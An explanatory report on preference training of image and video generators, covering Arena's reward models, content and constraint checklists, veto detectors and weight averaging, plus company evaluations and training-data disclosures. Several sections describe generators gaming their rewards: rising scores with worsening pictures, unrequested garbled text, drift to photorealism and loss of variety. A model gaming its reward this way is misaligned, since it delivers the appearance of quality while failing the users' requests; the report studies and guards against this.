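The preference reward comes from about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on more than 100 models, after the researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts. They fine-tuned Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B with a regression head and the Bradley–Terry loss. During training, they slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the images and added faint noise to make the reward model less sensitive to these details. Arena also uses reward models trained on votes to give new models preliminary ratings on its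 leaderboard.

To find out how much the number of votes matters, they saved the reward model at several points during its single pass through the data and used each version for Stage 1:

| Votes seen by the reward model | Win rate of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes. The next 5.5 million votes added 3.5 points, and the final figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

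It is also unclear whether this reward model is better than PickScore, the small public scorer from 2023. With Gemini as the judge, the Stage 1 model trained with Arena's reward model won 64.2% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the one trained with PickScore won 58.1%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the same models, the figures were 56.1% for Arena's reward model and 61.1% for PickScore.

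Neither reward worked well alone. Training FLUX.2-dev only on Arena's reward model gave a win rate of 50.7%, and training only on PickScore gave 46.1%. The scores kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. With Arena's reward model, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as before but left out more and more of what the prompt requested. The researchers blame the single overall score, because gains in beauty are easier to achieve and can hide losses of content.

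### A checklist of what the prompt requests

The first checklist rewards the generator for including that content. Arena had introduced it in June in *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used it both to test commercial models and to train open ones. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into yes/no questions and records which depend on others. During training, a VLM answers the questions for each picture, and the reward is the share answered "yes". If the answer to a question is "no", every question that depends on it also counts as "no".

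Suppose the prompt is "a silver kettle beside two lemons". The checklist might have five questions: is there a kettle, is it silver, are there lemons, are there exactly two, and is the kettle beside them? A picture of two lemons and a silver spoon has no kettle, so the questions about the kettle's colour and position fail automatically and the reward is 2/5, or 0.4. If the VLM answered every question separately, it might answer "yes" to the question about silver because of the spoon, which would raise the reward to 0.6.

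When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the dependencies, it won only 45.8% of comparisons with the version trained with the full method. They also checked the VLM's answers against one person's on 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Qwen3.5-27B, the VLM they used for training, agreed with the person 91.9% of the time, which leaves one or two disagreements in a typical checklist of about 18 questions.

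*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed checklists of explicit criteria as rewards for training image models, and Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) learn the criteria from preference data. The June experiments suggest that checklists work better for content than for beauty. When Ban, Xie and colleagues replaced PickScore with a second checklist, for aesthetics, the model followed prompts more closely but did slightly worse overall, and training needed about ten times as much computation.

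They therefore combined the content checklist with PickScore. People preferred the resulting model to the untrained one in 55.9% of comparisons. In the October study, training FLUX.2-dev with the content checklist alone gave a win rate of 36.6% and washed-out detail. Adding Arena's preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%.

### Penalizing additions when the prompt is strict

A checklist of requested content doesn't penalize extra objects, and they can raise the score if they make a requested idea easier to recognize. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and content drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

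Ban, Hsu and colleagues therefore added a constraint checklist of questions about whether the picture avoids things the user didn't want. Typical questions are whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of prominent objects not requested in the prompt. The reward is again the share of "yes" answers.

Many users, however, leave the details to the model and would not object to additions. Applying the constraint checklist to every prompt turned some backgrounds flat white. To prevent this, a language model classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict because it leaves little room for additions, while "Cat in red moccasins" is open. The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up 3,140 of the 10,000.

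Two of the researchers sorted 400 prompts themselves to check the labels. They agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. The model wrongly labelled 20 prompts as strict and missed 22 strict ones.

Limiting the constraint reward to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with Arena's reward model, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rate barely changed with Arena's reward model (55.6% to 56.2%) but rose from 49.9% to 61.1% with PickScore.

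Stage 1 combines the preference, content and constraint rewards with equal weights, normalizing each one before adding them, as Alibaba does.

### Two exploits and a veto

The researchers then examined 205 failures of their best Stage 1 model and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. The other was a drift toward photorealism, even when the prompt specified another style. For example, a prompt for an image in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, produced something close to a photograph. Unlike Alibaba, the researchers had not limited training to some of the sampling steps.

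Arena built a detector for each exploit by giving Qwen3.6-27B a fixed question. The detector for garbled text uses only the new picture, because garbled text is visible in a single image. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge in isolation, so the second detector compares the new picture with one the untrained model made from the same prompt to determine which is more photorealistic. This second detector runs only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

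The detectors can veto the preference reward. Let z be a picture's normalized preference score, and let v be 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The score used in training is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

If a picture has a preference score of +1.5 and a detector finds garbled text, the new score is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the original score is −0.5, max(z, 0) is 0, so the score stays at −0.5. Raising that score to 0 would reward the picture for the exploit. When the detectors find nothing, neither score changes.

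The veto removes the gain from an exploit but gives no bonus to pictures that avoid one. If it did, the generator could raise its reward by satisfying the detectors instead of making better pictures. For example, it might leave out lettering altogether, or make every illustration less photorealistic than the original model would have, whether or not that improved the picture.

The experiments support this design. With Arena's reward model, the win rate was 63.5% when the detectors acted as a veto and 52.6% when their verdicts were added to the other rewards. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Using the detectors without checking whether each one suited the prompt lowered the win rate to 55.9% with Arena's reward model but made no difference with PickScore.

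Training can still reinforce a picture with an exploit after a veto, because DiffusionNFT compares each picture's total reward with the average for its group. Suppose four pictures have preference scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 and are equal on the other rewards. If a detector vetoes the first, its preference score becomes 0 and the group's average falls from 0 to −0.375. The picture is still above average, so training reinforces it, though much less than it would without the veto. The picture also keeps its full content score, which could put it ahead of a clean picture that leaves out a requested object.

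The detectors also cover only the exploits that people had already found by examining a finished model. A generator trained with them can still learn to exploit another flaw in the preference reward, and it may produce garbled text that Qwen doesn't detect. An audit of the Stage 2 model's failures would show whether either had happened, but the researchers don't report one.

### Averaging the two models

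Stage 2 did not replace Stage 1, because the two models had different strengths. The Stage 1 model lost clearly to the untrained model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the Stage 2 model on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Clean text accounted for 9% of the Stage 2 model's wins and 3% of the Stage 1 model's, while the Stage 1 model did particularly well on composition. Stage 3 combines them by averaging the changes that training had made to the weights:

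ΔW = ½ ΔW₁ + ½ ΔW₂

This takes no further training. The only complication is that LoRA stores each change as a product of two smaller matrices, and averaging the factors does not average the products. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one change is 2 × 3 = 6 and the other is 4 × 1 = 4. The average change is 5, but multiplying the average factors gives 3 × 2 = 6. For the models trained on Arena's reward, the researchers joined the small matrices in a way that gives the exact average. For the PickScore models, they averaged the factors, which also worked.

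On the prompts that only the Stage 1 model had clearly lost, the averaged model won 56.0% of comparisons. Part of that recovery is probably luck, since new pictures would do better on some of those prompts even if the model had not changed. Comparing the averaged model with another average is more informative. Averaging across the two stages gave a win rate of 66.0%, while averaging two versions saved at different points in the same Stage 2 run gave 64.4%. With PickScore the difference was larger, at 62.6% for averaging across stages and 56.1% for averaging within Stage 2.

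### How much the models improved

These are the win rates for FLUX.2-dev with Arena's reward model. The researchers also tested the models on 791 prompts from a public benchmark that they had not used for training or for choosing a version:

| Training | Arena prompts, Gemini | Arena prompts, GPT-5.4 | Outside prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 52.7% |
| Content checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
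| Preference and content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| Stage 1, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Stage 2, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Stage 3, average of both | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

The guards did not raise the overall win rate. The 95% interval is 61.7% to 66.6% for Stage 1 and 60.9% to 66.0% for Stage 2, so the two are indistinguishable. The vetoes may still have worked, since they target two faults that may affect few of the prompts. But the researchers don't report counts of either fault before and after Stage 2, so the main evidence that the guards worked is the larger share of wins due to clean text.

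Stage 3's interval, 63.5% to 68.3%, also overlaps with Stage 1's. The averaged model did best under both judges and on the outside prompts, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The figures for Arena's own prompts are probably somewhat too high. For each method, the researchers saved five versions of the model and reported the one that Gemini rated best on those same 1,000 prompts, which favored versions that scored well by luck. The outside prompts avoid this problem, and Stage 3's win rate on them was 60.1%. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to simpler prompts, which leave less room for the checklists to help.

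Arena also ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs. The closest thing to a repeat is a version trained with PickScore on only 1,000 prompts, which Arena plans to release. Its win rates were 56.6% for Stage 1, 58.4% for Stage 2 and 61.5% for Stage 3, so averaging helped again.

Ideogram 4 needed one more reward, because preference training damaged its lettering. A VLM transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, so it can't read the expected words into a smudge. Each requested phrase then receives

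0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

If the prompt asks for "OPEN LATE" and the sign reads "OPEN LAT", there is no exact match, the similarity is 0.9, and one of the two words is correct, so the reward is 0 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37. Even with this text reward, preference training gave a win rate of only 26.6%. Adding the content checklist raised it to 40.1%, and then adding the constraint checklist raised it to 55.3%. The researchers saw no clear exploits in Ideogram 4 and stopped after Stage 1, so its results don't test the vetoes or the averaging.

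The strongest evidence comes from blind human votes on Arena's leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13 after Stage 3. This 69-point gain is far larger than the margins of error and implies that voters would prefer the trained model in about 60 of 100 comparisons. Most of the gain came from Stage 1, after which the model scored 1190. The remaining 12 points are within the margin of error, and Arena did not put the Stage 2 model to a vote, so the human ratings can't show what the vetoes contributed. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13, a small but probably real gain that implies about 53 wins in 100.

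The voters used the same website that had supplied the training votes and prompts, so the improvement may be smaller for people with other tastes or requests.

With its new rating, Ideogram 4 ranked above every other model with downloadable weights on September 4, but well below the best commercial models. An OpenAI model already led the overall ranking that Arena (2026) published on June 5, with 1385 points. In late November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ranked 11th with 1296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The recipe clearly improved a mid-ranking model, but it helped the stronger of the two models much less, and the researchers did not try it on a model near the top.

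## How companies decide that a model is better

Research papers on preference training mostly report automatic scores, such as PickScore or the object checks in GenEval, but these are now of little use for comparing commercial models. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that common tests give strong models nearly the same score, and that some scores agree less with human judgement as models improve. Many tests also use very short prompts, while professional users often write detailed specifications. Prompts in T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures combine objects and attributes correctly, average about 13 tokens.

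Companies compare models using human judgments, or using other models trained on human scores to imitate those judgments. They ask expert panels to rate outputs and enter their models on websites where the public votes.

### ByteDance's expert panels

*Seedance 1.0* introduced ByteDance's video benchmark, SeedVideoBench 1.0, which has 300 prompts for text-to-video and 300 for clips that start from a picture. ByteDance based the prompts on an analysis of real users' requests, and film directors helped write the criteria. The developers did not want to rely on public votes alone because they thought voters often reward attractive pictures and miss finer differences.

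The experts rated single clips from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied) on motion, prompt following, aesthetics and, if the clip was made from a starting picture, how well it preserved that picture. They also compared pairs of clips from different models, using the same three verdicts as in RewardDance, a method ByteDance calls good-same-bad. Ratings put many models on one scale, while direct comparisons can detect a difference between two clips that would both get a 4.

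SeedVideoBench's criteria changed with each version. Version 1.5 put more emphasis on vividness in action, camera movement, atmosphere and emotion, to penalize slow motion that only makes clips look stable. It also changed the definition of prompt following. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, a model may now add visual details or dialogue to a story if it keeps the user's main intention. Arena's constraint checklist penalizes unrequested additions when a prompt is strict, so an extra character that helps a model on SeedVideoBench could hurt it on Arena.

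Version 2.0 accompanied *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026), and added tests of storytelling and of editing and extending existing clips. ByteDance measured properties such as motion stability with automatic programs and sent aesthetics and other subjective qualities to experts for blind review. It calls a clip usable on some quality if it scores at least 3 and satisfying if it scores at least 4. These are the main text-to-video results:

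| Model | Average for motion | Usable motion | Satisfying motion | Usable prompt following | Usable aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.75 | 97.55% | 67.18% | 84.97% | 96.32% |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.10 | 82.82% | 28.22% | 58.90% | 91.10% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.73 | 67.13% | 6.57% | 53.63% | 74.39% |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.72 | 70.55% | 3.99% | 41.72% | 90.80% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.69 | 65.08% | 6.98% | 62.54% | 63.17% |
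| Seedance 1.5 | 2.39 | 46.93% | 1.23% | 54.29% | 96.93% |

A customer can use a clip only if its motion, prompt following and aesthetics are all acceptable. For Seedance 2.0, 97.55% of clips had usable motion and 2.45% failed, while 15.03% failed on prompt following and 3.68% on aesthetics. About 15% of clips fail on at least one measure if the failures overlap as much as possible, and about 21% do if they never overlap, so between 79% and 85% are usable before considering sound. Motion was less reliable in clips that start from a picture, with 87.05% usable.

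ByteDance doesn't say how many clips the panel judged, but the percentages fit 318 usable clips out of 326. That would put the sampling error at about two points either way, far too small to explain the lead over Kling 3.0. The benchmark divides text-to-video prompts into 30 categories, which would leave about 11 clips in each, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

A model's results can depend heavily on the version of the test. In December 2025, ByteDance described Seedance 1.5's motion as strongly competitive with rivals including Kling 2.6 and Veo 3.1. In the test for its successor, Seedance 1.5 scored lowest of the six models on text-to-video motion. The prompts and criteria had changed, and evaluators may also rate older models more harshly just after seeing a better one.

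Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's model, did worse than competitors in some of the detailed results, which makes the evaluation more credible. When asked to extend an existing video, Seedance got the top score for following the task in 32% of cases, compared with 89% for Veo 3.1, although Veo can only extend videos that it generated itself. When copying motion from a reference video, Seedance scored 2.71 for preserving the first frame, and Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31. ByteDance explains that Kling keeps the first frame nearly unchanged but then produces weaker motion. Such a model would do well if judged on preservation alone, just as videos with slow movement get higher stability scores.

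ByteDance doesn't explain how Kling 2.6 could average 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds on a scale that supposedly starts at 1. Perhaps evaluators gave zeros to clips with no animal sound.

### Alibaba's evaluation of Wan2.7-Image

Alibaba used a different calculation for Wan2.7-Image, which it described in April 2026. *Wan-Image* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a win score:

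win score = ( wins + ½ × pairs in which both pictures are good ) / all pairs

Suppose evaluators compare 100 pairs. They prefer Wan's picture in 40 and the rival's in 30, find both good in 20 and both bad in 10. Each side gets half of the both-good pairs, so Wan's win score is (40 + 10)/100 = 0.50 and the rival's is (30 + 10)/100 = 0.40. The good-same-bad margin would be +10%. An ordinary win rate of 50% means a tie, but a win score of 0.50 can be a clear lead because pairs in which both pictures are bad count for neither side.

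On this measure, Wan2.7-Image beat Seedream 5.0 Lite and GPT Image 1.5 overall and lost to Google's Nano Banana Pro, though it was about as good as Google's model at lettering and photorealism. Alibaba reports a pass rate of about 80% for two other tasks, editing a region the user marks and generating a series of matching pictures. The two-sentence section on quantitative evaluation refers to a chart but omits the number of judges, the number of prompts and the criteria for passing, so readers can't estimate the margin of error.

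### A judge trained on artists' scores

Expert panels are too expensive to convene for every experimental version of a model. Alibaba's Qwen team therefore trained a judge model, Q-Judger, to score pictures for its benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench.

Li and colleagues recruited 80 annotators with art-school degrees in photography, directing or fine arts. At least three annotators scored each picture against written criteria, without knowing which model had made it, and reviewed each other's verdicts. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on more than 130,000 of these labelled pairs of prompt and picture. This differs from training on votes because the annotators scored each picture on its own.

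The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, in both Chinese and English. Language models drafted the prompts, and artists rewrote or rejected the weak ones. The judge scores 56 specific points, such as whether lettering is correct or hands touch objects properly, leaving out any that don't apply. Each point gets a 0 for a clear defect, a 1 for a pass or a 2 for excellence. The program converts these scores to 0, 60 and 100, then averages them within 23 narrower abilities, then within five broad categories (quality, aesthetics, alignment, real-world fidelity and creative generation), and finally across the categories.

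The conversion favours reliability, because a picture that passes on two points averages 60, while one that excels on one and fails on the other averages 50. The scores also give a minimum failure rate. The best of the 18 models scored 20.9 for anatomy. Since a pass is worth 60, at most 35% (20.9/60) of its pictures judged for anatomy can have passed, so the judge found a clear anatomical defect in at least 65%.

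Separate scores can show a trade-off that a single score would hide. Seedream 5.0 scored 4.65 points higher than Seedream 4.5 on creative generation but 1.86 points lower on basic quality. Li and colleagues suggest that ByteDance prioritized creative abilities in the newer model.

To test the judge, senior experts rated images on a scale of 1 to 10, and the team compared the resulting ranking of the 18 models with the judge's. For Chinese prompts, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.92. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, this correlation is

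ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) )

With 18 models, a correlation of 0.92 means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 78, or 4.3 per model, so a model's position typically differs by about two places between the two rankings. The judge can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't determine whether Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, fifth with 57.84 points, is better than Seedream 5.0, sixth with 57.22.

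The correlation also doesn't show how often the judge would agree with a person about two pictures from the same prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cancels many random errors that would matter if the judge served as a reward model. In published figures, agreement on individual verdicts varies greatly with the question. Arena's judge agreed with a person on more than nine in ten questions about content, while ByteDance's OneReward model matched only about seven in ten aesthetic choices. People also disagree with each other about taste, so a judge can't be expected to reach 100%.

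A judge may also do better on pictures like those it was trained on than on new ones. The developers of Wan2.7-Image found that a reward model's accuracy on data held out from its own training set did not reliably predict how well it would train a generator, so they built a separate test from more varied sources. The same caution applies when companies use a judge on models built after the annotators did their work.

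### Public leaderboards

Artificial Analysis and Arena, which was created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, rank models by blind votes. Each vote is a single verdict that the user doesn't have to explain, so it combines beauty, accuracy, motion and anything else the user noticed.

The two sites rate models on separate scales. In June 2025, Artificial Analysis listed Alibaba's Wan 2.1 at 1000 points for image-to-video with a margin of error of zero, which suggests that the site fixed that rating and set the others relative to it.

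Ban and colleagues list a selection of Arena's text-to-image ratings from September 4, 2026. Five of the models also appear in Qwen-Image-Bench:

| Model | Arena, September 2026 | Qwen-Image-Bench, Chinese prompts, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 1261 ± 5 | 59.82 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1232 ± 5 | 59.45 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 1191 ± 6 | 57.84 |
| FLUX 2 Max | 1162 ± 4 | 55.33 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 1151 ± 3 | 50.81 |

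Alibaba's judge and Arena rank the five models in the same order, even though the judge learned from artists and Arena's ratings come from the public. The gaps between models differ, however. The judge scores HunyuanImage 3.0 far below FLUX 2 Max, while Arena's voters would prefer FLUX in only about 52 of 100 comparisons. Five models are a small sample, but the matching order is some evidence that Alibaba's benchmark doesn't unduly favour its own model.

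Seedream 5.0 Pro had 1258 points on the same date, a score indistinguishable from Nano Banana 2's. These models are no longer near the top. By late November, Seedream 5.5 was only 11th with 1296 points.

Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video lists on April 8, 2026. It had 1450 ± 15 points for text-to-video, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1371 ± 16. For image-to-video, it had 1449 ± 11 points, 29 more than xAI's Grok Imagine. Arena marked both of Seedance's ratings as preliminary. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Alibaba have all released newer video models since then, so the April rankings don't show which model is best in December.

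ByteDance stresses that its model won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, and concludes that motion and coherence matter more to viewers than resolution. The same leaderboard partly supports this, since Google's 1080p version of Veo 3.1 scored only two points higher than the listing without that label. Resolution therefore seems to have had little effect on the votes, and a company that improved only its resolution would learn almost nothing from this leaderboard.

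The gap was also much smaller in the public vote than in ByteDance's own evaluation. A lead of 79 points means that voters would prefer Seedance 2.0 to Veo 3.1 in about 61 of 100 comparisons. In SeedVideoBench, Seedance's motion was satisfying ten times as often as Veo's, so anyone who read only the satisfaction rates would expect Veo to lose nearly every time. Both results may be correct, because a satisfaction threshold can turn a moderate difference in average ratings into a huge difference in percentages, and voters also consider qualities other than motion.

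### Who designs the test

The developer of a model often writes the benchmark, chooses the competitors and selects the results to publish. ByteDance wrote SeedVideoBench, and its own model, Seedance 2.0, came first on every overall measure for all three kinds of video task. Seedance 2.0 also led Arena's lists, so the SeedVideoBench result doesn't prove bias, but a company naturally tests the abilities it has worked on. Developers also use test results to guide the next model. ByteDance had evaluators try to distinguish Seedance's clips from real footage and used the results to adjust the model's aesthetics. Once developers tune a model to a test, a better score on that test is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

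The choice of competitors matters too. Alibaba compared Wan2.7-Image with Seedream 5.0 Lite, and Qwen-Image-Bench also cites the Lite version as its reference for Seedream 5.0. ByteDance may not have released the Pro version by then, but readers who see only the name "Seedream 5.0" could easily think Alibaba's Pro model had beaten ByteDance's best.

Building the reward model and the judge on the same base model creates a less visible problem. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of their Qwen-based reward models with Q-Judger, another fine-tuned Qwen model. If Qwen models tend to miss a certain fault, the rewards won't penalize it and Q-Judger won't detect it. Human labels reduce this risk but may not remove it. Li and colleagues similarly criticize UniGenBench++, a benchmark whose labels come from Google's Gemini 2.5, because its scores inherit any biases Gemini has.

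In this case, the shared base does not seem to have produced the improvement. The benchmark scores rose most in two categories that had no reward models of their own, and human voters also preferred the trained version. A judge from another model family would be a simple additional check, because the choice of judge can change the result, as it did when Gemini and GPT-5.4 disagreed about Arena's reward model.

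Arena ranks models, sells evaluations to AI developers, and trains reward models on its users' votes. It has also ranked image models that it trained with those reward models. Users vote without knowing which model made an image, which limits Arena's ability to favour its own models. But Arena has far more votes from its users than any competitor has, so it can fit a model to their tastes more closely. A rating from another site would show how much of the resulting gain in ratings carries over to other people.

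The best-known dispute about gaming a leaderboard concerns Arena's ranking of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies privately tested many versions of a model before release, including 27 by Meta before Llama 4, and could then choose the best one. Arena disputed the analysis, replying that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer and that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases.

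The same kind of selection could affect image and video rankings. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a margin of error of ±15 points, as Seedance 2.0's did in April. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 12 points too high by luck. New votes after the release would remove that error, but not any real advantage the company gained by choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

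### Tests that would reveal reward hacking

A high overall score is compatible with several kinds of damage that preference training causes. Some evaluations check for particular kinds:

| Possible damage | A test that would reveal it | Who reports one |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same face or layout every time | Comparing many outputs for the same prompt | Not part of the Qwen-Image-2.0-RL or Seedance 2.0 evaluations |
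| Loss of unusual styles | Prompts that specify a style | Alibaba and ByteDance |
| Wrong or meaningless lettering | Prompts with exact wording | Alibaba and ByteDance |
| Slow or stiff movement | A separate score for vividness | ByteDance |
| Improvement only on familiar prompts | Prompts from an outside source | Arena |

Lack of variety is the easiest fault to miss. Q-Judger scores one picture at a time, and an arena user sees one picture from each model. If a generator gives every woman the same attractive face, each picture may still score well and win votes. To detect this, a company could generate ten pictures per prompt from different random noise, measure how similar they are, and compare the result with the same test on the model before preference training. *Wan-Image* advertises highly varied portraits but supports this with example pictures.

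Style and lettering are better covered. The 18 models in Qwen-Image-Bench differed more in their scores for lettering accuracy than on any of the other 55 points tested. ByteDance's panel gave Seedance 2.0 between 3.3 and 3.6 for following prompts that ask for text in a video, about the same as its overall average of 3.43. It scored lower on surreal motion (2.71) and visual style (2.93), though most competitors scored even lower on both. Low scores on unusual requests could mean that training had narrowed what the model can do, or that these requests are hard.

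Only a comparison of the same model before and after preference training can separate these explanations. Alibaba published one for Qwen-Image-2.0, based on human votes in eight categories, and the model improved in all eight. Alibaba also reports that preference training raised Wan2.7-Image's win score by 15% to 50%, depending on the task. Kandinsky Lab also had people compare its video model before and after preference training. ByteDance's evaluation of Seedance 2.0 includes older Seedance models and competitors but no version from before preference training. The evaluation therefore can't show which stage of training caused the model's low scores for surreal motion and style.

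## What companies publish about preference training, and what they leave out

ByteDance has disclosed less about training with each new video model. Its report on Seedance 1.0 described the annotation, reward models and training, while its report on Seedance 1.5 pro gave preference training a single bullet point. *Seedance 2.0*, from April 2026, goes straight from the introduction to the evaluation, and 27 of its 28 tables contain scores. It describes no reward model, training algorithm or preference data. The newsletter article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the model's architecture, size, training data and methods as undisclosed.

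ByteDance evidently still tunes its video models on human judgement, but it no longer explains how. The paper's introduction cites RewardDance and DanceGRPO among the components that ByteDance has integrated into its products but, as with Seedance 1.5 pro, the citations don't show which method trained the model. The paper also mentions an "aesthetic tuning process" that drew on the developers' test against real footage.

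The developers list high-frequency visual noise among the model's remaining problems. Reward gradients could be the cause, but so could the decoder or distillation. Outsiders would need at least a description of the training to judge which is more likely.

ByteDance introduced its next models with posts about their features. ByteDance Seed writes that Seedance 2.5 improves skin, eyes, textures, lighting and colour saturation to make clips look less artificial. Training too long on a preference score is known to cause excessive saturation, so ByteDance may have corrected the rewards, but better training data could have the same effect. ByteDance Seed's *Beyond Generation, It Understands Design* describes Seedream 5.0 Pro as specifically optimized for infographics, which could mean new data, a new reward or both.

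### What the law requires

For many closed models, the most specific public information about training data now comes from legally required documents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to document their training data.

Neither kind of document is designed to explain preference training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as a way for copyright holders and others to learn what kinds of data and content a provider used. A company can therefore answer every question in its summary without mentioning a reward model, even if it trained with one.

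Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reproduces the European Commission's instructions alongside the company's answers. Some of the questions relate to preference training. One is whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model. Another, on synthetic data, covers feedback from AI models in reinforcement learning. A third, on other sources, covers datasets labelled by people the provider commissioned and human data generated through reinforcement learning.

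### Midjourney and Black Forest Labs

Midjourney had never published its training method, but it now confirms that it trains on preferences. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (January 2026) lists "human-provided annotations, ratings, and preferences to help reinforce model learning". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (March 2026), which covers the V8 family, lists preference data for both images and video and states that the company trained on users' interactions with the model.

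Customers' ratings of image pairs are the obvious source of these preferences. But the documents don't explain what "reinforce" means, so it is unclear whether Midjourney trains a reward model on the ratings.

The source of the video preferences is less clear. When asked what kinds of user data it trained on, Midjourney ticked text and images but not video. Paid annotators may have judged the videos, or Midjourney may not count a vote on a clip as video data.

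Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole FLUX family and lists data from labelling services, paid contractors and users. It lists supporting reinforcement learning as one purpose of the datasets, but doesn't describe the algorithm or the rewards, or identify which FLUX models the company trained this way.

Black Forest Labs' European summary for FLUX 3, which it released in the EU in July, is harder to reconcile with this. The company lists human labelling among the image and video data, but answers "no" to the question about other sources, which covers commissioned labels and human data from reinforcement learning. These answers may be consistent, because that question covers only data that doesn't fit an earlier category, and the company could have reported labels from outside contractors as private data obtained from third parties. FLUX 3 may also have been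 trained without reinforcement learning from human judgements, but the summary doesn't include enough detail to tell.

### OpenAI, Adobe, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in one general sentence, which lists information from the public internet, from partners, and that users, "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. Human trainers might compare pictures, write captions or produce examples for fine-tuning. The sentence doesn't distinguish between these jobs, which have very different effects on a model.

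Adobe gives more definite answers about customer data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for Firefly Image Model 5, states that the company did not train on users' interactions with the model or on data from its other services. It also answers "no" to the question about other sources. Adobe did train on synthetic images, and it names Firefly Image Model 5 itself as one of the models that made them. A company may train a model on its own output as part of preference optimization, but it may also do so for distillation or to fill gaps in its data.

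In its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), Microsoft also denies training these image models on user data. The summary is unusually specific on some points. For example, Microsoft used 3D software to render pictures of billboards and other lettering to improve the models' spelling, and chose photographs with complex lighting to make light and shadow more realistic. The summary doesn't mention any preference data. Better lettering and lighting are common goals of preference training, but a company can also pursue them through its choice of training images.

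There is even less to compare for some of Google's and OpenAI's products. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the European summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Google's Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni, OpenAI's Sora 2 and several FLUX.2 models among those that appear to need a summary but for which it could not find one. Some of these summaries may exist, since AIAL complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that summaries are very hard to find, and that OpenAI keeps its own on a general help page instead of with the model's documentation.

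The same post, from August 7, reports a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. AIAL has since added summaries for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro. It gave all three a C for transparency and a D+ or D for usefulness.

### What transparency scores measure

The grades say little about how openly a company describes its preference training, as a comparison of four companies shows:

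| Company and model | Human labels or preferences listed | Trained on users' interactions | AIAL's grade for transparency | AIAL's grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, Firefly | None | No | C+ | B+ |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX 3 | Human labelling | Yes, unless customers opted out | B | C |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | None | No | C+ | C |
| Midjourney, V8 family | Annotations and preference data | Yes | D | D+ |

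Midjourney has the lowest grades but is the only one of the four to list preference data in its summary. AIAL grades the whole document, and Midjourney's answers on other subjects are vague. For instance, it says the websites it crawled include .com, .org and .net addresses.

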